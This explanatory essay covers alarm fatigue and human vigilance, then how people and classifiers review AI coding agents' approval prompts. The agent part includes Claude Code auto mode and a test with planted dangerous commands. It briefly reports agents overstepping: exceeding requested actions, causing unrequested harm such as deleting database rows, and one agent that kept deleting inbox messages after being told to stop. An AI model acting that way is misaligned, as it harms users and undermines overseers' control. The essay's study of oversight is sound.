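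Operators had been sleeping on the job during night shifts for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. According to the same paper's *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*, the NRC later said that it would fine 33 present or former operators and that all levels of plant management "either knew or should have known".

Night work makes people sleepy even when they have plenty to do, so Peach Bottom is weak evidence about the effects of monitoring itself. The video games suggest that boredom also played a part. The utility planned remedies that included less comfortable chairs and a new shift rotation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), and both mainly address sleepiness.

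The case is stronger evidence against treating several people in one room as independent safeguards, because colleagues are poor backups for each other if the whole shift has come to accept sleeping on duty.

Routine supervision didn't stop the inattention in either workplace. One case was exposed by a crash and the other by a tip, so neither helps estimate how often such inattention occurs. Counting enforcement actions wouldn't help much either, because similar cases may be treated differently. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* criticizes the NRC for treating another sleeping case far more leniently in 2007.

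### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

Loss of skill is hard to see while the automation is working, so it is useful to measure how well people perform without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Performance could have risen or fallen, because working with AI might train doctors as well as weaken their skills.

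The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, according to the news site The Decoder. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that the rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In an analysis that also accounted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after exposure to AI.

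A drop of six percentage points means about one patient in 17 left without a finding the same doctors would have made before. At the two ends of the interval, the figure would be one in 10 or one in 63.

The study was observational, so it can't rule out the effects of other changes between the two periods, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. It also covered one AI system and only very experienced doctors, so the effect on trainees could be larger or smaller. The interval may also be too narrow. It's almost exactly what a simple calculation gives for 1,443 unrelated examinations split evenly between the periods, but just 19 doctors performed them. If some of those doctors' performance declined sharply and others' not at all, the average change for doctors in general is less certain than the interval suggests.

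It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. They were still doing some examinations without AI, and a few months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have searched less thoroughly because they were used to AI pointing growths out. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. The detection rate would fall in either case, but a doctor who has stopped searching carefully might recover as soon as someone points this out, while one who can no longer recognise a growth needs retraining.

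An overseer can also become inadequate because the AI improves, even if the overseer forgets nothing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, applies Bainbridge's point that skills fade without practice to people who supervise AI. It offers no measurements of overseers over time, but it does show how quickly AI can improve. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, where human experts score about 65 percent, a leading model scored 39 percent in 2023 and the best now scores about 94 percent. A reviewer who could correct the 2023 model may be unable to judge the current one.

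### Telling habituation, justified trust and lost ability apart

An operator who responds to fewer warnings than they did six months ago may have become habituated to them, learned correctly that the system rarely needs checking, or lost the ability to recognise a fault. A log of response rates looks the same in all three cases.

Whether trust is justified depends on the stakes as well as the system's record. A check is worth making when

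p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that the case is faulty, h is the chance that the check catches the fault, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that a check takes one minute and catches 90 percent of faults, and that each missed fault costs ten hours of repairs. Checking then pays if more than one case in 540 is faulty. If the system improves from one fault in 100 cases to one in 1,000, a reviewer who stops checking has made a sensible decision. If a missed fault can kill someone, L is so large that the same reviewer should carry on.

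The Tempe operator's trust fails this test. A perfect record on all 73 of her earlier runs would still be consistent with a serious failure on up to 4 percent of runs. She also had a specific reason to watch the road, because operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the car was driving itself.

The phone experiment gives the clearest evidence of habituation. Changing a warning's appearance prevented much of the decline, even though it added no information about the app. At the end, the students still recognised what was dangerous, rating their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the harmless ones. Some may have concluded that the rule didn't matter because nothing bad happened when they broke it, but that wouldn't explain why a new colour or animation helped.

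Comparing different kinds of alert can also help show whether fatigue explains dismissals. Ray and colleagues discuss a study of medication alerts in which doctors wrongly dismissed warnings about drug interactions more often than other kinds, although these warnings didn't have the highest dismissal rate overall. Doctors who were simply tired of alerts should have dismissed every kind at a similar rate, so these doctors had more likely underestimated how serious interactions were. A stricter rule for when to show the warning, the usual remedy for alert fatigue, might then do little to reduce wrongful dismissals and leave some dangerous combinations without a warning. Stating the severity more clearly would probably work better.

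The table shows what each explanation predicts. Work by Vance and colleagues supports the habituation predictions in the first two rows, while the rest are mostly inferences from what the terms mean.

| What the organisation does | Habituation | Justified trust | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the operator a few days away from the signal | Responses partly recover | Little change | No improvement |
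| Changes how the signal looks | Responses improve | Little lasting change | No improvement |
| Tells the operator about a real failure | May help for a while | Checking increases, especially for similar cases | The operator tries harder but still misses faults |
| Says that a fault is present and allows time to find it | The operator finds it | The operator finds it | The operator often misses it |

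Real operators will often show a mixture of these patterns, and some changes fit none of the columns. For instance, drivers learn what satisfies an attention reminder, and experienced users of coding agents change how they supervise.

To use these comparisons, an organisation has to collect some data before the system goes live. It needs to test each operator's skill without the automation, as a baseline for later tests. It also needs a log of each signal's type and appearance, how many similar signals the operator had recently seen, what the operator did, and whether the signal turned out to warrant a response.

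Logs often don't show whether a response was appropriate. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of medical alerts and found that only three reported whether dismissals were appropriate. Only one had a working definition of alert fatigue, which measured fatigue by the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring it instead as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes, but nobody has validated that measure.

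The main obstacle is the number of dangerous cases needed. To detect a fall from 87 to 76 percent, as in the group with changing warnings, an organisation would need about 190 dangerous cases at the start and another 190 later to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. A site with one real danger a month would take more than 30 years to collect both sets.

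## Setting how many alarms a person receives

Designers have little control over how rare real dangers are, but they can decide how often the system interrupts someone about a possible one. Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is dangerous, and a detector flags 99 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day and one real one. If each alarm takes three minutes to investigate, the false ones will take about five hours a day.

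The share of alarms that are real is

p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the base rate, h is the share of dangers the detector flags and f is the share of harmless cases it flags. When dangers are this rare, f matters far more than h. Raising h from 99 to 100 percent leaves the share of real alarms at about 1 percent, whereas cutting f from 1 percent to 0.01 percent raises it to about half. One danger a day is also a generous assumption. If one action in a million were dangerous, the reviewer would deal with about 10,000 false alarms, over 100 days, for each real one.

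### Hospital monitors

Bedside monitors provide some of the most detailed records of people working under such conditions. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco, which had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. Most of the 2.56 million alarms were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, or one about every eight minutes, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

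Four nurse scientists judged 88.8 percent of 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythms to be false. The share ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97 percent for one kind of slow rhythm. Even the true alarms seldom required treatment. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill, set off 168 true alarms (excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode). Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Staff had to pick these 12 out of about 3,500 ventricular tachycardia alarms.

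*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) measured how nurses responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues did not. The researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children for a total of 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long a nurse took to enter or look in. An alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Only 12.9 percent of alarms about patients' condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0 percent on the general ward.

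Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had set off many non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. The times below come from the researchers' statistical model.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

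In the unmodelled ward figures, the median response took 9.8 minutes after the fewest alarms and 8.3 minutes after the most, so the typical response was no slower. But the time nurses took to answer three-quarters of the alarms rose from 18 minutes to 58. A hospital that tracked only the median would have missed this increase. However, the figures for the patients with the most alarms are based on only 58 alarms.

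The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be slow because of alarm fatigue, in which people respond less strongly after many needless alarms. Other possible reasons are that the nurse is busier than usual or already knows that the child keeps kicking a sensor loose.

A larger study by the same group, of 38 nurses and 100 children, did adjust for such differences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that recent exposure to non-actionable alarms did not affect response time in that study. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, about one in 235. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They also responded sooner if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention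 (5.5 minutes rather than 10.7), and much sooner if they had only one patient.

Nurses responded to the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary from the children's hospital where the study took place. The hospital concluded that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms mattered. That is probably right, but the average comes from at most 50 alarms, and the definition of "actionable" may make the nurses look better than they were. If the team classified alarms as it had in 2015, any alarm that a nurse answered at once and treated was automatically actionable, while one that stopped before anybody came counted only if a reviewer decided that somebody should have come.

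Deaths are the strongest reason to take the problem seriously, but they are poor evidence about its cause. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) counted 98 alarm-related events that US hospitals and other providers reported to the accrediting body between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died. The Joint Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, but the reports also listed alarms that staff had wrongly turned off (36), missing or inadequate alarm systems (30) and alarms that people could not hear everywhere (25). Fewer alarms would not help a nurse who is out of earshot, though they might have made staff less likely to turn alarms off. Reporting was mostly voluntary, and The Joint Commission warns against drawing conclusions about frequency or trends. The figures also leave out emergencies in which staff answered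 the alarm in time, so they can't show how much a heavy alarm load raises the risk of death.

### Prescribing alerts

An alert in prescribing software interrupts someone who is already at the screen, so distance and hearing don't matter. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings.

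More than a quarter of the reminders, and nearly a third of the drug warnings, were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats, and 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit. The number of patients or visits made no difference, nor did the number of months since a new reminder first appeared.

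If each extra reminder caused a 30 percent drop in the acceptance rate, the number of reminders a clinician accepted per visit would be proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number shown. That expression peaks at about three, and the median clinician received 3.2. Past the peak, another reminder would reduce the total number accepted as well as the percentage. The calculation is only suggestive, because the study compared different clinicians, and those who see more reminders may have sicker patients and less time for each one.

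Ancker and colleagues could not determine how many of the overrides were justified, because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand, and they had no information on how severe each interaction was. A doctor is right to dismiss a warning about two drugs that the patient has taken together safely for years. Nurse practitioners accepted drug warnings about four times as often as physicians did, which could mean that they were more careful or that they knew less pharmacology and so were less able to reject a bad warning.

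People can also ignore alerts without being worn out by them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant explained that staff did not rely on their system's ineffective alerts and so felt no fatigue. This may be comfortable for the staff, but it leaves the hospital with a safeguard that nobody uses.

### Limits in control rooms

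Process industries set explicit limits on the number of alarms. The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (4th edition, 2024), from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the guide's benchmarks as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Many hazardous plants would struggle to meet them. At one Esso site, operators routinely dealt with 300 to 400 alarms a day, and investigators counted 8,500 in a single 12-hour shift, compared with the 72 that the benchmark for steady operation would allow.

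The detector at the start of this section would stay well below the limit of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, if its 101 daily alarms came evenly around the clock, yet 99 percent of them would be false. A rate limit reduces the demands on the operator's time but doesn't make the alarms reliable, so a design needs a separate target for the share that are real.

Alarms can also come in bursts that an average doesn't show. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws on EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2 to define an alarm flood as a rate higher than the operator can manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

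Alarm floods are dangerous because they tend to come during emergencies. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, lists an excessive number of alarms among the failings because it made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a shut control valve as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process to help operators work out what was wrong. The unit was kept running when it should have been shut down. With so many failings, it is unclear how much reducing the number of alarms alone would have helped. Software that supervises hundreds of AI agents could produce a similar flood if one faulty update made them all misbehave at once.

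Alarm priorities are meant to show the operator what to deal with first in a flood. In a thesis that compared a company's alarms with the industry standards, Hills found that the company gave high priority to five or six times the recommended share, which defeats this purpose. Meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting the total number of alarms by 90%, and *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (Energy Institute, 2016) notes that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant.

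### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

The "cry wolf" hypothesis holds that people who receive many false alarms start to ignore alarms or respond to them more slowly. In laboratory experiments, people quickly learn to do this. In some of these experiments, they respond to roughly the same share of alarms as turn out to be true, a pattern called probability matching.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy, even when most alarms are true. If 80 percent are true and both kinds of error are equally harmful, someone who responds to every alarm is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who responds to a random 80 percent is right only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If there were 100 false alarms for each real one, a reviewer who matched and couldn't tell them apart would respond to about one alarm in a hundred, and so would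 miss about 99 percent of the dangers the detector had caught.

Field data from air traffic control suggest otherwise. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft coming too close together. Across five facilities, 47 percent of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss true alerts or respond late to them more often, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

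This is good evidence that false alarms need not ruin a skilled person's performance, but it doesn't apply easily to other jobs. Controllers are already following the aircraft, so they can check an alert against what they know of the traffic. A nurse in the corridor can't see the patient, and someone who reviews only the actions an AI monitor flags may have no independent knowledge of what the AI is doing. The false-alert rate of 47 percent is also much lower than the 88.8 percent among the heart-rhythm alarms judged in San Francisco. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. And when a controller acted before the alert, that shows they were paying attention, but not whether they would have trusted an alert about something they had overlooked.

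Other aviation studies leave the question open. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisances. They based this partly on how often and when controllers responded, so the estimate can't be used to test whether controllers were right to ignore the alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes the most extreme case, in West Africa, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. With so few true alerts, there is almost no opportunity to find out whether controllers would still respond to one.

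The hospital and aviation results are consistent if people respond to how likely they think a particular alarm is to be real, and not only to how many they have heard. The nurses in the 2017 study hurried to lethal-rhythm alarms and to children who had already needed help. A high false-alarm rate may do limited harm where people can tell alarms apart or check them easily, but it is likely to do much more where every alarm looks the same and checking takes effort, as with many software warnings.

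Too few alarms affect people differently from too many. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming that all is well when it is silent). False alarms reduce compliance, and missed dangers reduce reliance. An operator who learns that the system misses dangers will therefore go back to checking the process directly, if there is time and something to look at.

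### Cutting alarms, and what it costs

The easiest way to reduce alarms is to find out where they originate, because a few sources often produce most of them. In the San Francisco study, one patient accounted for 45 percent of the heart-rhythm alarms that the researchers judged. The electrical signal from this patient's heart was weak in most recording channels but adequate in one, and software that used every channel could have avoided many of the false alarms. Another patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and set off 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the settings. Fixes like these reduce alarms without causing more misses, because they either make the detector better at telling danger from normality or prevent alarms about conditions the staff already know about.

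Removing repeated alerts loses a small number of acceptances, which an organisation can estimate from its own logs. In Ancker's study, clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode later repeats 87.9 percent of the time, so suppressing those repeats would have lost about 12 acceptances for every 100 interruptions avoided. For drug warnings, the equivalent loss was one in a thousand, though the logs can't show whether that one mattered.

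Waiting briefly before sounding an alarm removes alarms about conditions that soon pass. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan newborn unit, recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87 percent lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed every remaining alarm by half a minute and hidden brief, recurring drops in oxygen. Some of the short alarms may still have been useful, because, as *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* points out, a nurse may have repositioned the baby or turned up the oxygen without touching the monitor. For an AI agent, delaying an alarm is safe only if the action is delayed too, because damage such as a deleted database does not correct itself.

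Training staff to handle alarms better seems to achieve less. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses dealt effectively with 39 percent of alarms before they received a manual and 47 percent afterward. They still silenced, ignored or were late to answer more than half.

Recent reviews suggest that the problem remains unsolved. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some hospitals had disabled alarms because alarms had previously exhausted the nurses. For prescribing software, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists remedies such as ranking alerts by severity and using machine learning to suppress those that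 a doctor is likely to reject. The supporting studies show only that each remedy is feasible at a single site. A model trained on the alerts doctors dismiss would also learn to suppress alerts like those they dismissed by mistake.

After the easy reductions have been made, the remaining way to reduce alarms is to raise the threshold, which always means missing more dangerous actions. The table shows this tradeoff for the detector at the start of the section, assuming that its evidence scores for harmless and dangerous actions follow normal curves of equal width.

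| False alarms a day | Dangers flagged | Dangers missed a year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 4 | 1% |
| 10 | 94% | 22 | 9% |
| 1 | 82% | 64 | 45% |

Reducing false alarms is worthwhile only if the person's response improves enough to make up for the additional dangers the detector misses. If a reviewer facing 100 false alarms a day correctly handles 60 percent of the real ones, the detector and reviewer together stop 59 percent of dangers. To match that, the reviewer would need to handle 63 percent of the real alarms with ten false alarms a day, or 72 percent with one. Those improvements seem achievable. But a reviewer who already handles 95 percent should keep the 100 alarms, because at one a day even a perfect reviewer would stop fewer dangers. A designer therefore has to measure the response at more than one alarm rate before choosing a threshold. The real curves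 may also have longer tails than the normal distributions used here, which would change every figure in the table.

It is harder to show that reducing alarms was safe than to show that it made the room quieter. The five San Francisco units had 12 life-threatening episodes of ventricular tachycardia in a month. If a hospital raised its alarm thresholds and then missed none of 12 such episodes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22 percent. Checking a random sample of cases that raised no alarm doesn't help much when dangers are rare. At the strictest setting in the table, a reviewer would have to examine about 57,000 unflagged actions, on average, to find one danger the detector had missed.

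## Judging approval prompts for AI agents

An AI agent that asks for approval before every command works like a detector that flags everything. It asks about every dangerous action, but nearly all its requests are false alarms, and the person alone has to pick out the dangerous ones. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from coding agents.

### How a coding agent asks

A Claude Code approval prompt shows the proposed file change or shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). The user can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands. Users can also write standing rules in a settings file or start a session in a mode that skips all permission checks.

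In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The mode replaces the person with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. In the first version, as Anthropic describes it, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder went ahead without review, and the classifier judged everything else. Its input included the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations could not lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocked an action, the agent received the reason and tried another way to do the task. Auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

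*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from two companies and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of how people answer these prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

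Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

People refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Even if breaks or shorter sessions prevented this decline, people would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. The testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have included a larger share of people who clicked through quickly from the start.

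### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

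If both had to approve a command before it ran, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent. Adding the person raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

People refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2 percent of the 116 it allowed. (The 95 percent interval for the second figure is about 2 to 11 percent.) If the two sets of misses had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. A command that the classifier misses probably looks harmless to many people too. But even 16 catches would have raised the joint rate only to 90.5 percent, so the low human catch rate reduces the joint rate more than the overlap does.

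If each session had 50 prompts, people would have answered more than 50,000 prompts to stop six dangerous commands that the classifier let through, even with a danger planted in every session.

The 5 percent figure may not apply to other kinds of command. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the 116 misses could come from one or two that were unusually hard to recognise. Clearly dangerous commands also give people little chance to use their main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing what they meant. Anthropic found that in most of its first classifier's misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change did not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user would know if they read the prompt.

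### Why the testers caught so few

In some other experiments, people refuse a much larger share of dangerous requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually refused 60 percent of those that overstepped. In another group, an automated reviewer blocked about 54 percent, so it had no clear advantage over people.

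Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests. Most of these were probably harder to recognize as unsafe than Anthropic's commands. In one example, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the report from data the user had said not to share.

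So people did better on subtler dangers, most likely because dangers were common in both experiments and judging requests was the participants' whole job. Anthropic's testers met one danger among many harmless prompts, and each prompt interrupted their coding. The results of Wolfe's image searches and the 1993 flight simulation suggest that people catch a smaller share of dangers in those conditions, but comparing the two experiments with Anthropic's test can't show how much of the difference comes from rarity and how much from the competing work.

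Some testers may also have reasonably approved the command because they were working in a disposable environment, where nothing of value was at risk and careful checking wasn't worth the time. A developer whose own production database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they're being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the 13.6 percent could be too low or too high for ordinary work.

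### What the prompt shows

Hossain and colleagues divided their volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different prompt.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
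| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

d′ rises from about 1.3 in the top row to about 1.8 in the bottom row, meaning people became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. They also became somewhat more inclined to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging the information may have helped further, but this is uncertain because the interval for that difference includes zero.

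Better prompts also take longer to answer. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 100 a day, reviewing would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence display, based on the median times. Despite the extra time, people still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests in an experiment where half the requests were unsafe.

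Many real prompts, like those in the top rows of the table, show a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a factor in 105. Of those 105, uninformative prompts contributed to 31. In 80, the user had allowed actions to proceed without a prompt, so a clearer prompt would have made no difference.

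### Approval in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, perhaps partly because they usually see a plan once, in plain language, while they are already thinking about the task. The 97 percent covers only the prompts that people see, and many users have arranged to see fewer. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about 1 percentage point a week. Many of the rules let the agent run anything written in a language such as Python, which in effect allows almost any command. About 62 percent of users had either skipped permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If people catch 13.6 percent of dangerous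 commands when asked, and a quarter of dangerous commands come up in sessions with the checks off, they catch about 10 percent overall.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain this. About 64 percent of the developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61 percent. They checked the code but often neglected actions the agents took while producing it, although a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

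Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more casually. The participants were volunteers reporting their own behavior, and some quick approvals may reflect justified trust, but the results give little support to the idea that warning people about past incidents will make them read approval prompts.

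Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent made to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without looking. They may be more careful people, or having something concrete to inspect may help people review more closely.

Letting users write their own rules hasn't solved the problem. In another of Yan's groups, participants could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40 percent of the actions that went too far, 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that ran.

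Software that learns from past approvals may make matters worse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. A system that stops asking after ten quick approvals could permanently allow actions that a tired user was approving out of habit.

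### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also tried to measure directly how much harm gets through. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data, and had a model grade each one for harm the user had not explicitly requested. Serious harm, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

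These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so we can't tell which mode did more harm per session without knowing the flagging rates. For example, the safety systems might flag 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto-mode sessions, perhaps because people leave auto mode running on bigger tasks. If so, out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in the work they were doing.

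### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users rely less on prompts and more on interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the use of full automatic approval had roughly doubled by a user's 750th session, while interruptions rose from 5 percent of the agent's turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) The data predate auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, so automatically approved actions ran without that check.

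The two trends fit a shift from approving to monitoring. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. Most turns probably need no interruption, so this figure doesn't prove inattention.

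The reasons people give for interrupting an agent matter more than how often they do it. In Anthropic's data, the most common reasons were that the agent needed missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the top five, though some of the corrections may have prevented one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers cited the agent misunderstanding the task as a main reason for intervening, and 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command. A rising interruption rate is therefore decent evidence that people are steering the agent, but weak evidence that they would stop it from causing harm.

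Relying on interruption also gives up the main advantage of a prompt, which is that the action waits for approval. Yan recounts how an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile Claude Code turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Supervising a turn that long is similar to Mackworth's vigilance task, except that the supervisor probably has other work open on the screen.

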